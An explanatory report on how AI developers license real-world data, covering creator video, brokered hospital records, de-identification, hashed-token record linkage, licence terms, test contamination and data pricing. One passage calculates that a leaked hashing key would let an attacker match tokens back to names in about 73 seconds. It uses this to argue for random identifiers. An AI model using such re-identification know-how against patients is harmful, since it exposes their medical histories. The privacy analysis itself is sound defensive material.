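# Markets in real-world data for AI training: health records, audio, video and human movement

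## What is traded in these markets, and by whom?

Real-world data is recorded in the course of life or work rather than generated by a model. In medicine, the term means data from routine care rather than from trials. Much of it has never been on the public web. Hospitals hold patients' records, call centres hold recorded conversations, studios hold unreleased footage, and factories can film their own workers. Companies that train AI models now pay for access to this data, but they rarely buy it outright. Most pay for permission to train on it, on stated terms and often through an intermediary.

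Peter Hollens, a singer with a decade of a cappella videos on YouTube, earned $33,000 in the year to October 2025 by licensing about a thousand hours of old video to companies that build video-generating models, Jones (2025) reported in *The AI boom is turning old content into cash cows for creators*. He expected to earn more from the licences that year than from YouTube advertising. Troveo, a company in Texas, labels the videos and licenses them to the AI companies. Hollens has 1,400 hours to offer and can license each repeatedly, because Troveo's terms leave ownership with the creator and don't limit the number of licences, according to AIM Research's *Troveo’s $4.5M Gamble Turns Creators into Winners Amid AI’s Insatiable Data Frenzy*.

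The roles in this deal recur across the trade. The data subject is the person whom the data describes or records. The data holder possesses the data and licenses it out. A data broker, here Troveo, gathers data from many holders and licenses it to others. The developer trains the model. Hollens's case is unusually simple because he was both subject and holder, so the person recorded agreed to the sale and was paid. Jones does not name the developers that bought Hollens's footage, so an outsider cannot tell which models were trained on his singing.

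In medical data, the data subject, the supplier and the broker are different parties. Gradient Health supplies scans from which it has removed identifying details. In Pulse 2.0's interview *Protege*, the head of the broker Protege describes how Gradient licensed those scans through his company, together with clinical notes and patient histories from other sources. The patients scanned are the data subjects, but the contracts are between companies.

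### What a developer pays for

A model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training software runs an example through it, measures how far the output is from the right answer (such as the next word of a text or the next frame of a film) and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the numbers capture patterns in the examples. A model trained on few examples of something, such as a rare tumour or a hand folding a towel, tends to handle it badly.

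More training data improves a model's performance, but each additional unit adds less than the one before. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) describes performance as rising with the size of the data set raised to a power, typically between 0.3 and 0.5. The paper also distinguishes two stages of training that create different kinds of demand. Pre-training uses enormous general collections, where volume matters most, while post-training uses smaller, carefully chosen sets that sell at premium prices. Developers also keep some of the data they buy out of training and use it as an evaluation data set, to test a model on examples it was not trained on.

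A licence is a contract that permits stated uses of data while the holder keeps its own rights in it. Copying data does not use it up, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas find that most licences are non-exclusive, so the holder can license the same archive to several developers at once. Permission for "AI use" is too vague, because a holder may allow some AI uses and not others. Lorica (2026), in *Something changed in how AI gets fed*, gives the example of an academic publisher that opened selected books to AI research products for retrieval, meaning that the software may look up a passage when it answers a question, but withheld the right to train on them.

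Scraping involves no such contract. A program copies whatever it can reach on public pages, usually without the knowledge of the people who made them. Jones cites an investigation by The Atlantic that found hundreds of thousands of news organisations' YouTube videos in AI training sets. Google, which owns YouTube, trains its Veo 3 video model on the site's videos without paying the creators directly or letting them opt out. The distinction between scraping and licensing has begun to weaken. Lorica describes a system, still in closed testing, that sends crawlers a price for access.

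Paid annotation is another separate trade, and a large one. People label existing data or write new examples for a fee. Epoch AI, a research group, names Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing among the established suppliers. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* quotes a Bloomberg report that Scale AI, another supplier, had revenue of about $870 million in 2024. Commissioning is a similar trade, in which a buyer pays for new data made to its specification, such as an expert's worked solutions or custom footage. People who do annotation or commissioned work know that they are producing data for somebody. Hospital records and old phone calls were made for other reasons, so training on them is a secondary use, meaning a use for a purpose other than the one the data was collected for. Most of the disputes over consent in these markets arise from secondary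 use.

In its older sense, "data broker" means a firm that sells profiles of people to advertisers. California's order against one such firm, Datamasters, listed 435,245 addresses that the firm had labelled with Alzheimer's disease, according to AI CERTs. The buyer of that list wants to reach the people on it, so the list is worthless without the addresses. An AI developer wants patterns that hold across thousands of patients and has little use for any one patient's name. A broker in training data can therefore de-identify its records, which means removing or altering details so that the data is no longer readily tied to a person, and still have something to sell. But a medical history without a name still contains far more about a person than a labelled address does, so the training trade is not more private in every respect.

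### Health, sound, film and movement

Health records are the clearest case of data that the web lacks. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists medical data among the fields where scarcity is acute, along with high-quality code and mathematical text. Anyone can scrape textbooks and advice pages about an illness, but these seldom follow one patient over several years, with the scan, the doctor's note, the test result and the outcome. Developers are therefore interested in multimodal corpora, which combine kinds of data and ideally link them for the same person or event. HistAI (2025), which holds pathology data, offers developers hundreds of thousands of whole-slide images (digital scans of tissue on glass) with the pathologists' reports on the cases, so a model can learn what a specialist concluded from the tissue as well as how it looks.

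Audio covers both speech and music. The web has plenty of each, but people have usually rehearsed or edited what they publish. Ordinary phone calls, with their interruptions and half-finished sentences, seldom appear there. When developers buy music, they pay partly for the format of the recordings and partly for clear rights to use them. The deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas gathered include independent labels' "stems", the separate recordings of each instrument or voice that a producer mixes into a song. They also include a catalogue of songs whose rights the seller had already cleared for AI training.

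Scarcity explains less of the demand for video, because there is more footage online than most developers could process. Buyers are instead looking for permission to use footage, good picture quality and unpublished material. They pay more for high-quality 4K footage, drone video and 3D animation, according to a Bloomberg report that The Decoder summarises. Artistic merit matters little. Hollens told Jones that "your worst takes are worth just the same" as the best ones, which makes sense for models that have to reproduce movement, sound and facial expression, because a botched song contains as much of these as a good one.

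Developers use movement data to train robots. This data includes egocentric video, which is first-person footage from a camera worn on the head or body, and motion capture, which tracks the position of body parts over time with markers, sensors or cameras. Text and images had accumulated for decades before anyone trained on them, but robots, as Lorica puts it, had no "internet of physical experience". Developers have started to build a substitute from video of people. One company reports using more than a million hours of human video. Another project turned roughly 1,900 hours of first-person footage into more than 18,000 hours of robot-format data by mapping human actions onto robot bodies and inserting robot arms into the picture. Lorica regards human video as raw material that still falls short of robot experience. A video of a hand lifting a cup, for example, does not record how hard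 the fingers press or which motor commands a robot would need to do the same.

### Why developers began to pay

Brokers who wrote to companies in 2026 to ask for their internal files explained the demand for this data by saying that public data was exhausted, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* quotes similar statements by Elon Musk, who claimed that AI has used up all human data for training, and by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who said that the world has reached "peak data".

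Other sellers seem to argue the opposite. In *Building the Marketplace for AI's Most Valuable Asset* (2026), a podcast from the venture capital firm a16z, Protege's chief executive discusses "the myth that we've run out of data". The two pitches are compatible, and both suit a broker with plenty of private data to sell, since scarcity on the public web raises its price. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas repeat an estimate from OpenMined, which itself works on access to private data, that AI models have used less than 0.01% of the world's data. This is weak evidence of how much useful data remains, because the percentage measures volume, which includes duplicates such as server backups.

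*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a study by Epoch AI, gives the best independent estimate of the stock of usable public text written by humans: around 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate adjusts for quality and for the possibility of training on the same text more than once. The study projects that, if trends continue, language models will use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if developers "overtrain" models by feeding them more text than their size strictly calls for. The sellers' claim therefore has a serious forecast behind it, though 2026 is at the early edge of the range. The forecast covers only text, so it does not show whether film or medical scans are in short supply.

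Web data grows roughly linearly, while the computing power available for training grows exponentially, according to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*. Developers can respond by licensing real-world data, but they can also repeat the data they have, generate synthetic data or pay experts to write more. It is unclear how licensed real-world data compares with these alternatives. Protege's chief executive argues on the a16z podcast that it beats synthetic data, but according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), no company has released tests that compare training on real-world data with the alternatives.

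Copyright risk is another reason to buy licensed data. In September 2025 the AI developer Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle authors' claims over the use of their books. In Luminate's *Protege Media Is Licensing Video to Train AI*, Davis, a representative of Protege, which sells licences, expected the settlement to push other developers towards licensing. He also argued that buying a licence is easier than complying with different rules in every country. Davis has a commercial interest in this view, but some developers advertise the same advantage to their own customers. Moonvalley markets its video model Marey to film-makers as "commercially safe" because its material comes from licensed content, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Legal risk has not ended scraping, however, and Troveo's chief executive told Jones that many of these companies still do it.

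The simplest reason for this demand may be that developers are building different kinds of systems. A model that holds a spoken conversation needs recordings of speech, and a robot needs examples of movement. Developers would need this data even if the web held ten times as much text as Villalobos and colleagues estimated.

### From news archives to specialist brokers

The early sellers were large and negotiated their own deals. Shutterstock, a stock-image company, licensed pictures and video to Meta, OpenAI, Google and Apple between 2021 and 2024, for $25 million to $30 million a deal, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas. News organizations followed, and OpenAI signed agreements with the Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer in 2023. In February 2024, Google agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for its users' posts. That May, OpenAI signed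 a deal with News Corp, owner of the Wall Street Journal, for more than $250 million over five years. By June, a researcher at Epoch AI had compared the use of human writing to a "literal gold rush", Fortune (2024) reported.

In September 2024 the film studio Lionsgate agreed to let Runway, a video-model developer, use its catalogue. *AI video startup Runway scores a first-of-its-kind deal* (Meyer, 2024) presented the agreement as the first of its type.

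Smaller holders could not easily make such deals themselves, so brokers emerged to serve them. By January 2025 Troveo and a competitor, Calliope Networks, were negotiating on behalf of individual video creators, and Troveo's chief executive said the company had paid out more than $5 million. PetaPixel's *AI Companies Are Paying Content Creators For Their Unpublished Videos* (2025) quotes a talent agent, Dan Levitt, who expected the profitable period to last only a couple of years. It is too early to say whether he was right about creators' footage, but the wider trade has spread. It had reached pathology slides by late 2025 and extended in 2026 to company emails, including those of a bankrupt airline whose files Google bought.

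Oderinwale and Kazlauskas offer an economic explanation for the brokers' importance. A buyer cannot judge a data set without examining it, and anyone who examines it can copy it. Examining the data also doesn't show whether the seller had the right to sell it, since a medical scan, for example, doesn't show whether the patient gave valid consent. Both problems favour a broker who can vouch for the data and document its provenance, meaning where it came from and on what terms.

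### How little is public

Most of these transactions remain private. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas worked from announcements, company filings and press reports, and call the result "incomplete but representative". It is hard to test whether it is representative, because the missing deals are undisclosed. Public lists probably lean towards famous sellers, who have reasons to issue a press release, and towards listed companies, which have to report their income. The publisher Wiley, for instance, reported $23 million from AI licences in a filing to shareholders. Axios' *What AI knows about you* (2024) noted that most developers do not say where their training data comes from. Brokers disclose totals when it suits them. Troveo's chief executive said that a handful of creators have each earned more than $1 million, while one creator who had signed up in June 2025 told Jones that autumn that she had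 earned nothing so far.

Estimates of the market's size also warrant caution. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the data industry, says that no good statistics exist but reports a rough estimate from investors and insiders of over $10 billion a year, nearly all of it from about five companies. That figure includes custom data that developers order from experts. The brokers' emails to companies cited more than $45 billion of spending by AI laboratories on private data, but those emails were sales pitches, and Newsroom America's summary gives no source for the number. Neither figure shows separately what developers pay to license existing records, recordings and footage.

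## How does a broker assemble a training set?

Protege, a New York company founded in 2024, brokers most of the kinds of data described so far, from doctors' notes to motion capture. Its chief executive, Bobby Samuels, used to lead the privacy business at Datavant, whose software links patients' records. Another founder, Travis May, previously co-founded and ran Datavant, according to Protege.

Protege raised $10 million in 2024 and $25 million in August 2025. In January 2026 the venture capital firm a16z led a further $30 million round, which several existing investors joined, according to Protege. In March 2026 the company put its total funding at about $65 million. The investment made a16z a part-owner of Protege, and a16z also produced the podcast on which Samuels argued for real-world data. Protege had more than 100 data partners in August 2025 and "hundreds" by the end of that year,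 according to SiliconANGLE's *Protege raises $30M to grow governed marketplace for AI training data* (2026).

In January 2026 Protege said it had "access to" more than 3 billion clinical notes, 100 million medical images, and over 500,000 hours each of video and audio, according to AlleyWatch's *Protege Raises $30M to Solve AI Development's Biggest Bottleneck*. Some of this data may stay with its holders until a developer orders it. The company's figures also don't show how many patients the notes describe or how many of the images have a matching note, which would matter more than the totals to a developer that wants a multimodal corpus.

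### Recruiting holders

A hospital or a sports league may have a valuable archive but not know how to sell it. Protege, a broker, offers to estimate what the archive is worth, check it against privacy and copyright rules, and convert the files into a form developers can use. It keeps 25% to 30% of the licence fee on average, according to The Information's *The One-Year-Old Startup Notching Data Deals For Model Makers* (2025). In the summer of 2025, Protege signed up Ekstraklasa, the Polish football league, whose match footage gives video models examples of people kicking and turning.

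Holders also want some control over where their data goes. Labelbox, a rival broker, promises that a holder can approve the description of its data before any buyer sees it and can exclude any type of record at any time. It also promises to tell the holder who the buyer is and what the buyer intends to do before the holder signs. These promises protect the organisation that has the records but give no say to the people described in them.

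Some of Protege's suppliers are also intermediaries. In May 2025 Syndesis Health (2025), which runs a network of hospitals and other health organisations, agreed to offer its data through Protege. The data covers 70 million patients at more than 500 facilities in 15 countries, and includes scans, prescriptions, laboratory results and doctors' notes. In March 2025 Shaip (2025), a company that supplies AI training data, put health records on the platform, along with recordings and transcripts of doctors dictating their notes. Centaur Labs, an annotation company that became a Protege partner in January 2025, can label the material for developers.

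A record from the Syndesis network therefore passes from a hospital to Syndesis, then to Protege, then to a developer. That takes at least three agreements, and the patient is not a party to any of them. The intermediaries save the developer from negotiating with 500 facilities, but each company in the chain depends on what the previous one told it about the data.

### What a developer can verify about consent

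A careful broker has to trace the rights in a data set back along this chain. It can ask Syndesis for its contracts with the hospitals and check whether they allow another company to license the records for AI training. It can also demand a warranty, a contractual promise that the supplier had the right to pass the data on. The developer can then ask Protege for the same documents and a similar warranty.

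A developer cannot match a de-identified record to the patient's consent form, because the form has a name on it and the record doesn't. Only the hospital, or someone else who kept the key linking names to records, could do that. The developer can at best read a blank copy of the form, if there was one, and trust that the hospital used it. A patient who later withdraws permission faces the same obstacle, because the withdrawal takes effect only if every company along the chain can still find the right record.

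In their announcements, Syndesis and Shaip named no source hospitals and did not mention patients' consent. Shaip promised that all its data was de-identified and complied with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. HIPAA generally lets hospitals share de-identified records without patients' consent, so that promise could be true even if no patient had agreed. Syndesis's records come from 15 countries, so HIPAA compliance alone would not show that they were shared lawfully.

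Syndesis also offers to collect new data on request, such as genetic data or readings from wearable devices. A developer is in a much better position with new data than with a ten-year-old scan, because before collection starts the developer can check what patients will read and sign, and insist that the form mention AI training.

### Removing names and joining records

De-identification can happen at several points in the chain, and the earlier it happens, the fewer companies see people's names. Gradient Health de-identifies its scans before they reach Protege. Labelbox requires identifiers to be removed before records leave the holder's systems. Protege offers de-identification as a service to holders that need it.

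Tables are the easiest material to de-identify. A program can delete the column of names, but a doctor's note may mention the patient's daughter or employer in the middle of a sentence. Samuels acknowledged in 2024 on FinThrive's podcast *Healthcare Rethink* that the industry had less experience with notes and images than with tables. One technique for notes is to replace each real name or date with a realistic invented one, as *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) does with its patient data. If the program misses a real name, a reader can't easily tell it from the invented ones. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is still unclear how well text-scrubbing tools in general prevent re-identification.

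Removing names makes it harder to combine data from different sources. Suppose one company has a woman's chest scan and another has her blood tests. To join them, a broker must know that both belong to the same woman, but the companies should not have to exchange names to find out. The usual solution is a token, a string of characters that stands in for her identity.

Each company starts by writing her details in an agreed format, such as GARCIA, MARIA, 1970-03-12, F. Its software then feeds this line, together with a secret key, into a hash function. This is a formula that turns any input into a string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, and there is no practical way to run the formula backwards. In symbols:

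token = H(key, surname + first name + birth date + sex)

Both companies get the same token for Maria Garcia because they use the same details and the same key. They delete her name, keep the token and send the records on. Whoever joins the two files matches the tokens without learning who she is. A system can also encrypt each company's tokens with a different key, so that even if the companies obtain each other's files, they cannot match them without the go-between.

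Datavant sells software of this type, which runs on the holder's own systems so names don't have to leave them. Datavant puts its volume at a trillion records a year. Protege describes joining records from many sources in its announcements but does not name the software it uses.

N3C, a US research collaboration on Covid-19, divides the work further. Hospitals send their clinical data to a secure research database and their tokens to a separate organisation, which the Regenstrief Institute calls the "Linkage Honest Broker". The honest broker can work out which tokens match but has no clinical data. A commercial broker could copy this arrangement, though it would have to pay another organisation to do the matching.

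Tokens can link records from different people or fail to link records from the same person. Missed matches occur because a hash function is designed to produce a completely different output after even the smallest change in the input. If one clinic writes "Ann" and another "Anne", the tokens have nothing in common and the software misses the match. The same happens when somebody changes her surname. Women change their names at marriage more often than men, and clerks spell some foreign names in several ways, so a linked data set can contain fewer complete histories for such patients even if every hospital sent all its records.

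The opposite error is to link the records of two different people. Among 10,000 people of the same sex who share a first name and surname, with birth dates spread evenly over 80 years, there are about 50 million possible pairs. Roughly one pair in 29,200 will share a birth date, so about 1,700 pairs of different people will have identical tokens. A model trained on the linked data would learn from some records that combine one person's scans with another person's notes.

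Software can reduce missed matches by making several tokens from looser combinations of details, for instance by using only the first letter of the first name, but this produces more false matches. Datavant advertises a product that uses machine learning and reference data to connect records "even when PII [personally identifiable information] has changed". Readers would need an error rate, ideally one for each group of patients, to judge how much the product helps.

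The secret key matters as much as the formula. An attacker who obtains the key doesn't have to reverse the formula, because names and birth dates are easy to guess. Ten thousand surnames, a thousand first names, a hundred years of birth dates and two sexes make about 730 billion combinations. A computer that tests ten billion a second can try them all in 73 seconds and produce a table that matches tokens to names. A broker should therefore replace the tokens with random numbers before delivery, since the developer needs to know only which records belong together.

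### From a request to a delivery

The broker then has to find out exactly what the developer wants, which can be difficult. Samuels's *The world needs an AI lab — for Data* gives the example of a purchasing department that asks for "nature footage" or "medical conversations". The researchers who will train the model want something more specific, but the request omits the details that determine whether the data is useful. Samuels told Pulse 2.0 that Protege's early customers in media first asked for huge volumes of video, but soon wanted footage with particular camera movements or lighting.

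A broker meets such a request largely by filtering. Protege's platform lets developers search, filter and combine data sets. Protege says they can filter its motion capture by performer, body part or type of movement. For a request for scans of early lung cancer, a broker might discard duplicates, unreadable files and scans from patients with no recorded diagnosis. Each filter also changes who is left in the data. If a developer asks only for patients with complete five-year histories, the data will tend to exclude people who moved house or lost their insurance.

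Before paying, the developer will want to examine the data. The broker can send a small sample, or it can answer questions about the data without sending any. Datavant and the health data company Century Health offer drug companies the second option. Researchers can assess whether a set of patient histories suits their study "in minutes—not months", without receiving the records, according to HIT Consultant's *Century Health and Datavant Partner to Accelerate Real-World Data Access* (2025). This prevents the developer from copying the records before paying. But a count of suitable patients doesn't reveal badly written notes or blurred scans, so a developer would be unwise to skip the sample.

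John Snow Labs' *Dataset to Deidentification to External Sharing*, a software vendor's guide, recommends a last check just before delivery, in which the sender opens the finished package and confirms that it contains none of the files flagged during de-identification. It also recommends keeping the details of the de-identification run, so that someone can later trace how a given file came to be included. IHE's *De-Identification Handbook*, from a health-technology standards body, adds that the monitoring and audits should continue once the system is in use. Outsiders cannot see how closely any one broker follows these recommendations.

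The whole process is still faster than the alternative. With Gradient's scans, Protege helped cut delivery from months to weeks, by Samuels's account.

### What the licence permits

Brokers and developers seldom publish their contracts, but the published licences of smaller vendors and universities contain many of the same terms. A licence first lists the permitted uses. Dynamoi, a small vendor of music-industry data, allows customers to use paid data for AI training, testing and retrieval, but not to resell it. A university may permit much less. Anyone who wants the patient data behind *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* must complete ethics training and sign an agreement, and may then use the data to evaluate clinical AI.

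Permission also has to cover whatever the developer makes from the data. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) builds its test cases from MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records that researchers can obtain after completing training and signing an agreement. The cases therefore inherit the conditions of the original licence, and nobody may redistribute them publicly. The models' scores on the test contain no information about individual patients, so the test's makers could publish them freely. A trained model falls between the two because it can sometimes reproduce pieces of the records, though it is not a copy of them. In 2024, Samuels himself raised the risk of models "spitting back training data". If the licence doesn't say which conditions apply to a trained model, the two sides will have to settle that later.

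Exclusivity and duration mostly determine the value of the deal. An exclusive licence is likely to cost more. Duration can be ambiguous. A two-year licence could mean that the developer may train new models for two years, or that it must also stop offering the models it has already trained when the term ends. The second reading would make the data nearly worthless for a commercial product.

Health data licences commonly forbid re-identification. The ban is useful because de-identification is imperfect, but it binds only those who signed the licence, not someone who steals the files. Audit clauses let the broker inspect how the developer stores and uses the data, although an auditor would struggle to prove that no engineer had kept a copy or added the files to another project.

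Liability clauses specify who pays if a patient sues or a supplier lacked the rights to the data. A developer will usually want an indemnity, which is the broker's promise to cover its losses, but the broker can only cover what its money and insurance allow. Protege has raised $65 million, while Anthropic's settlement with authors cost $1.5 billion. Unless the broker is very well insured, a developer that buys licensed data for legal safety still carries the largest risks itself.

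Deletion is the hardest term to carry out. Erasing the delivered files is simple, but training on a record slightly changes a great many of the model's numbers, and every later example changes them again, so nobody can isolate and remove one patient's contribution. The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without the record, which can cost many millions of dollars for a large model. Researchers have developed cheaper "unlearning" methods that adjust the finished model, but it is difficult to confirm that these have removed everything. A contract that requires deletion when the licence ends should therefore specify whether it covers only the files or also the models trained on them. If it covers only the files, a patient's data can go on influencing a product long afterwards.

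### Keeping test data apart from training data

An evaluation data set is informative only if the model has never seen the cases in it. Turner explains in *We built a tool to protect your dataset from simple scrapers* that test questions "no longer measure generalization", meaning performance on unfamiliar material, once they enter the training data. This can happen unintentionally. Anthropic disclosed that about 250,000 transcripts from a paper on its models' behaviour had entered its training data from the public web. An early model then invented details based on the paper's fictional scenarios.

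Medical records have to be divided between the training and test sets by patient, not just by document. A patient with cancer may have fifty notes that repeat the same diagnosis. If forty of them are in the training set, a model can do well on the other ten by recognising the patient. Linkage errors can defeat this separation, because if the tokens fail to connect a woman's records at two hospitals, they can end up in different sets without anyone noticing.

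Protege supplied the data for two medical tests run by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. In MedCode, a model chooses billing codes for a patient's visit, and certified human coders prepared the correct answers. MedScribe uses 100 scoring guides to mark clinical notes written by a model. In February 2026 the best model scored 88% on MedScribe but only 56% on MedCode. By 29 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the top MedCode score, 63.57%, according to Vals AI's *MedCode* (2026). Both tests separate the data by patient, which makes it less likely that the gain on MedCode came from memorised cases.

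Protege also sells evaluation data under its own name. Its first seven sets cover tasks such as detecting lung cancer early and sorting patients' messages about skin problems by urgency. Protege argues that existing tests are poor. It reviewed more than 800 public health care benchmarks and found that under 5% met its standards for transparency and realism, and fewer than 10% combined several kinds of data. The criticism may well be right, but Protege chose the standards and sells a replacement.

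The company promises that its evaluation data does not overlap with training data. It can check this against the data it has sold, but not easily against data a developer bought elsewhere. Most licences are non-exclusive, so a hospital network may have supplied the same patients' data through another broker. A developer that receives the test files could also train on them later. It is safer for an independent tester to keep the files and run the models itself.

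Selling both training data and tests creates a conflict of interest, even if no record appears in both. A broker that designs a test knows which skills it measures, and can sell developers training data that resembles it. Scores would rise and customers would be pleased, whether or not the models had become more useful to doctors. The broker also profits when a test exposes a weakness, because it can sell the data to fix it. There is no public evidence that Protege has steered its tests in this way, but its research arm, DataLab, makes both training and evaluation sets. Protege says most of the largest US technology companies work with DataLab.

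Samuels insists that DataLab is "not a data broker" and compares it to the research laboratories that build AI models. He also plans a system of quality scores for data sets, modelled on the FICO scores that American lenders use to judge borrowers. But a credit score is useful to a lender partly because the borrower doesn't calculate it, whereas Protege would be grading data sets in a market where it sells them. Outside involvement would help. On MedCode, Vals AI publishes the results, independent coders wrote the answers and a Harvard professor advised on the design, so Protege's influence is limited mainly to the choice of patients. Even so, choosing patients with unusually tidy records would inflate every model's score.

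## How are prices set, and who is paid?

In 2024 the stock-image company Freepik licensed about 200 million pictures to AI developers for 2 to 4 cents each. The same year HarperCollins, a publisher, licensed non-fiction books for training at $5,000 a title, with half going to the author. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list both deals. It is much harder to explain either price than to see why a book costs more than a stock photo.

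*DaDaDa* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why most of the usual ways to set a price fail for data. A seller can start from its costs, but each further licence costs almost nothing to supply. It can start from the income the data will bring, but nobody knows that in advance, and the same data may earn a great deal in one product and nothing in another. The remaining method is to compare similar sales, which works for houses because buyers can look up past sale prices, but data sellers rarely publish theirs. Of the 16,147 data products that Sun and colleagues found listed on nine marketplaces, only 30.5% showed a price above zero. Another 6,706 were free, and the sellers of the remaining 4,510 left the price to negotiation. Much of this was retail, marketing and financial data, and there is little reason to expect hospitals to be more open about the prices of their archives.

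### Same data, different buyers

The value of a data set also depends on what the buyer already has. Zhang and Zhu (2025) studied this in China for *Neither Consent nor Property*. One of them worked for four months at a research institute attached to the Shanghai Data Exchange, advised two AI start-ups and interviewed more than 30 people in the trade. Start-ups with few medical images gained a lot from each new batch, but established companies with large collections would pay little for more of the same. To these companies, another 10,000 routine cases from a minor hospital might be almost worthless, while a much smaller set of rare-disease cases could be worth a lot.

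Two buyers with equally accurate models can value the same data differently. *Selling Training Data* (Huang, Zhao and Zhong, 2024) gives the example of two companies whose software screens a chatbot's responses for harmful content. Out of 100 safe and 100 harmful responses, company A's software wrongly blocks 20 safe ones and lets 40 harmful ones through. Company B's blocks 16 and lets 44 through. Both are right 70% of the time. A data set that corrected all the missed harmful responses but only 55% of the wrongly blocked safe ones would raise A's accuracy to 95.5% and B's to 96.4%, so B should be willing to pay slightly more.

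A seller might therefore try to offer each company a tailored data set at its own price. Huang and colleagues show how a buyer can get around this. Company A can retune its software to let everything through, which on its own lowers accuracy to 50%. But the data set meant for B corrects all the mistakes A now makes, so A reaches 100% after buying it. Once buyers can do this, the seller in the example earns most by offering one complete data set to everyone at one price. The result holds more generally, under a technical condition on how buyers differ. It assumes a single seller that can produce any data set, even a perfect one, for free. No broker is in that position, but the example suggests why a simple price might survive in a market where every buyer wants something different.

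### Paying before looking

Buyers hesitate to pay for data before seeing it, and sellers hesitate to show it before being paid because buyers could then copy it. *Data Valuation and Selection in a Federated Model Marketplace* (2025) calls this deadlock Arrow's information paradox, after the economist Kenneth Arrow.

Zhang and Zhu add that the seller often can't judge the data either. Someone selling a used car usually knows its faults, but a hospital may know that its scans are sharp and its records complete without knowing how much they would improve a buyer's model. So buyers judge the hospital instead, and in Zhang and Zhu's words "price the dataset by pricing the seller". They pay more for data from top-ranked hospitals because they expect better equipment, fuller records and more unusual patients. This is a reasonable shortcut, though it can undervalue excellent records from a small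 hospital.

Buyers also ask for samples, and often make a small purchase before committing to a large one. Even a good sample is a poor guide to rare cases, which may be the part of the archive that matters most. If a disease affects one patient in 10,000, a random sample of 500 patients has about a 5% chance of including anyone with it.

Researchers have proposed ways to price data that buyers can't inspect before the sale. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026) describes an auction in which sellers state both a price and the quality of their data. The buyer then checks the winner's claim against the data delivered, which discourages exaggeration. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) suggests training a small model on the data and using its improvement to estimate the data's value for a large one. This works only if the data helps both models to a similar degree, which according to the paper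 still needs testing on larger models. Both sides would also have to trust a third party to run the trial without giving the data away.

### Five ways to charge

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas find that buyers and sellers still negotiate most deals one at a time. They nevertheless distinguish several forms of payment.

Under per-unit pricing, the buyer pays for each book, picture, song or minute of video. Independent music tracks have sold for €0.30 to €2.00 each, and video for $1 to $4 a minute. This works best where the units are easy to count and similar in value, and where a publisher or platform can gather enough of them to interest a developer. However, it gives the seller a reason to include everything it has, regardless of quality.

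Under an aggregate licence, the developer pays a fixed fee for access to a whole archive for a limited time. Most of the large news deals take this form. OpenAI pays the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith at least $16 million a year, plus a variable amount. News Corp took part of its $250 million in credits for OpenAI's services. These credits probably cost OpenAI less than their face value, so the headline figure is hard to interpret. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas add that a publisher that builds its systems around those credits will find it expensive to switch to another AI company. Smaller holders may get a single payment. According to Newsroom America, the brokers who wrote to companies about their internal files quoted one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million, and one suggested in an email that $2 million was possible.

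In service pricing, the buyer pays for work on the data, such as labelling or cleaning it. The platform that organises the work takes a fee and pays the annotators.

For commissioned data, the buyer usually pays the experts' hourly rate plus a margin for the company that recruits them. Civil rights lawyers could earn $400 an hour for this work in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor, one such recruiter, had annualized revenue of about $450 million by 2025. Commissioned data is much easier to price than an archive because the people doing the work can say what they charge per hour.

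In the remaining form, a company offers a free service under terms that let it use whatever people put in, and nobody pays at first. Reddit gave its users a free discussion site and later licensed their posts to Google. The users got something of value in exchange for their posts, but nobody set a price for them, and most users had written theirs before they could have known about the Google deal.

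Free public collections limit what sellers can charge under any of these arrangements. A developer that can download billions of web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, has little reason to pay for similar data. Buyers have even more power over publishers. In *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, Pachal (2026) argues that AI companies now set the terms and that publishers lack the leverage to change them.

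### A fair split for linked data

Dividing the payment is a separate problem when a developer needs data from several holders. Suppose one holder's scans would raise a model's accuracy by 2 percentage points, and another holder's notes on the same patients would raise it by 3, but using both, linked patient by patient, would raise it by 9. The extra 4 points come from combining the data, so it isn't obvious how the two holders should share the payment.

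Each holder could ask to be paid for what the developer would lose without its data. Without the scans, the gain falls from 9 points to 3, so their holder would be paid for 6. Without the notes, it falls to 2, so their holder would be paid for 7. The developer would then pay for 13 points of improvement but get only 9. If each holder were instead paid for what its data achieves alone, the scans would count for 2 points and the notes for 3, so the developer would pay for only 5 of the 9.

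The Shapley value, a method from game theory, gives an answer that adds up. It considers every order in which the data could arrive and averages what each data set adds. If the scans come first, they add 2 and the notes then add 7. If the notes come first, they add 3 and the scans then add 6. The shares are therefore:

scans = (2 + 6) / 2 = 4

notes = (7 + 3) / 2 = 5

In *Data Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) applied the Shapley value to training data and showed that it is the only rule that meets their conditions for a fair valuation. One condition is that data sets that contribute equally must be valued equally.

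At an invented price of $10,000 a point, the scans alone would be worth $20,000 and the notes alone $30,000, but the linked set would be worth $90,000. The extra $40,000 comes from the model being able to learn from a shadow on a scan together with the doctor's explanation of it. The Shapley value divides this extra amount equally between the two holders, regardless of whose archive is larger. Buyers disagree about price because the value of the scans depends on what data they already have. A developer that already has the notes gains 6 points from the scans and could pay up to $60,000 for them, while one without the notes should pay no more than $20,000.

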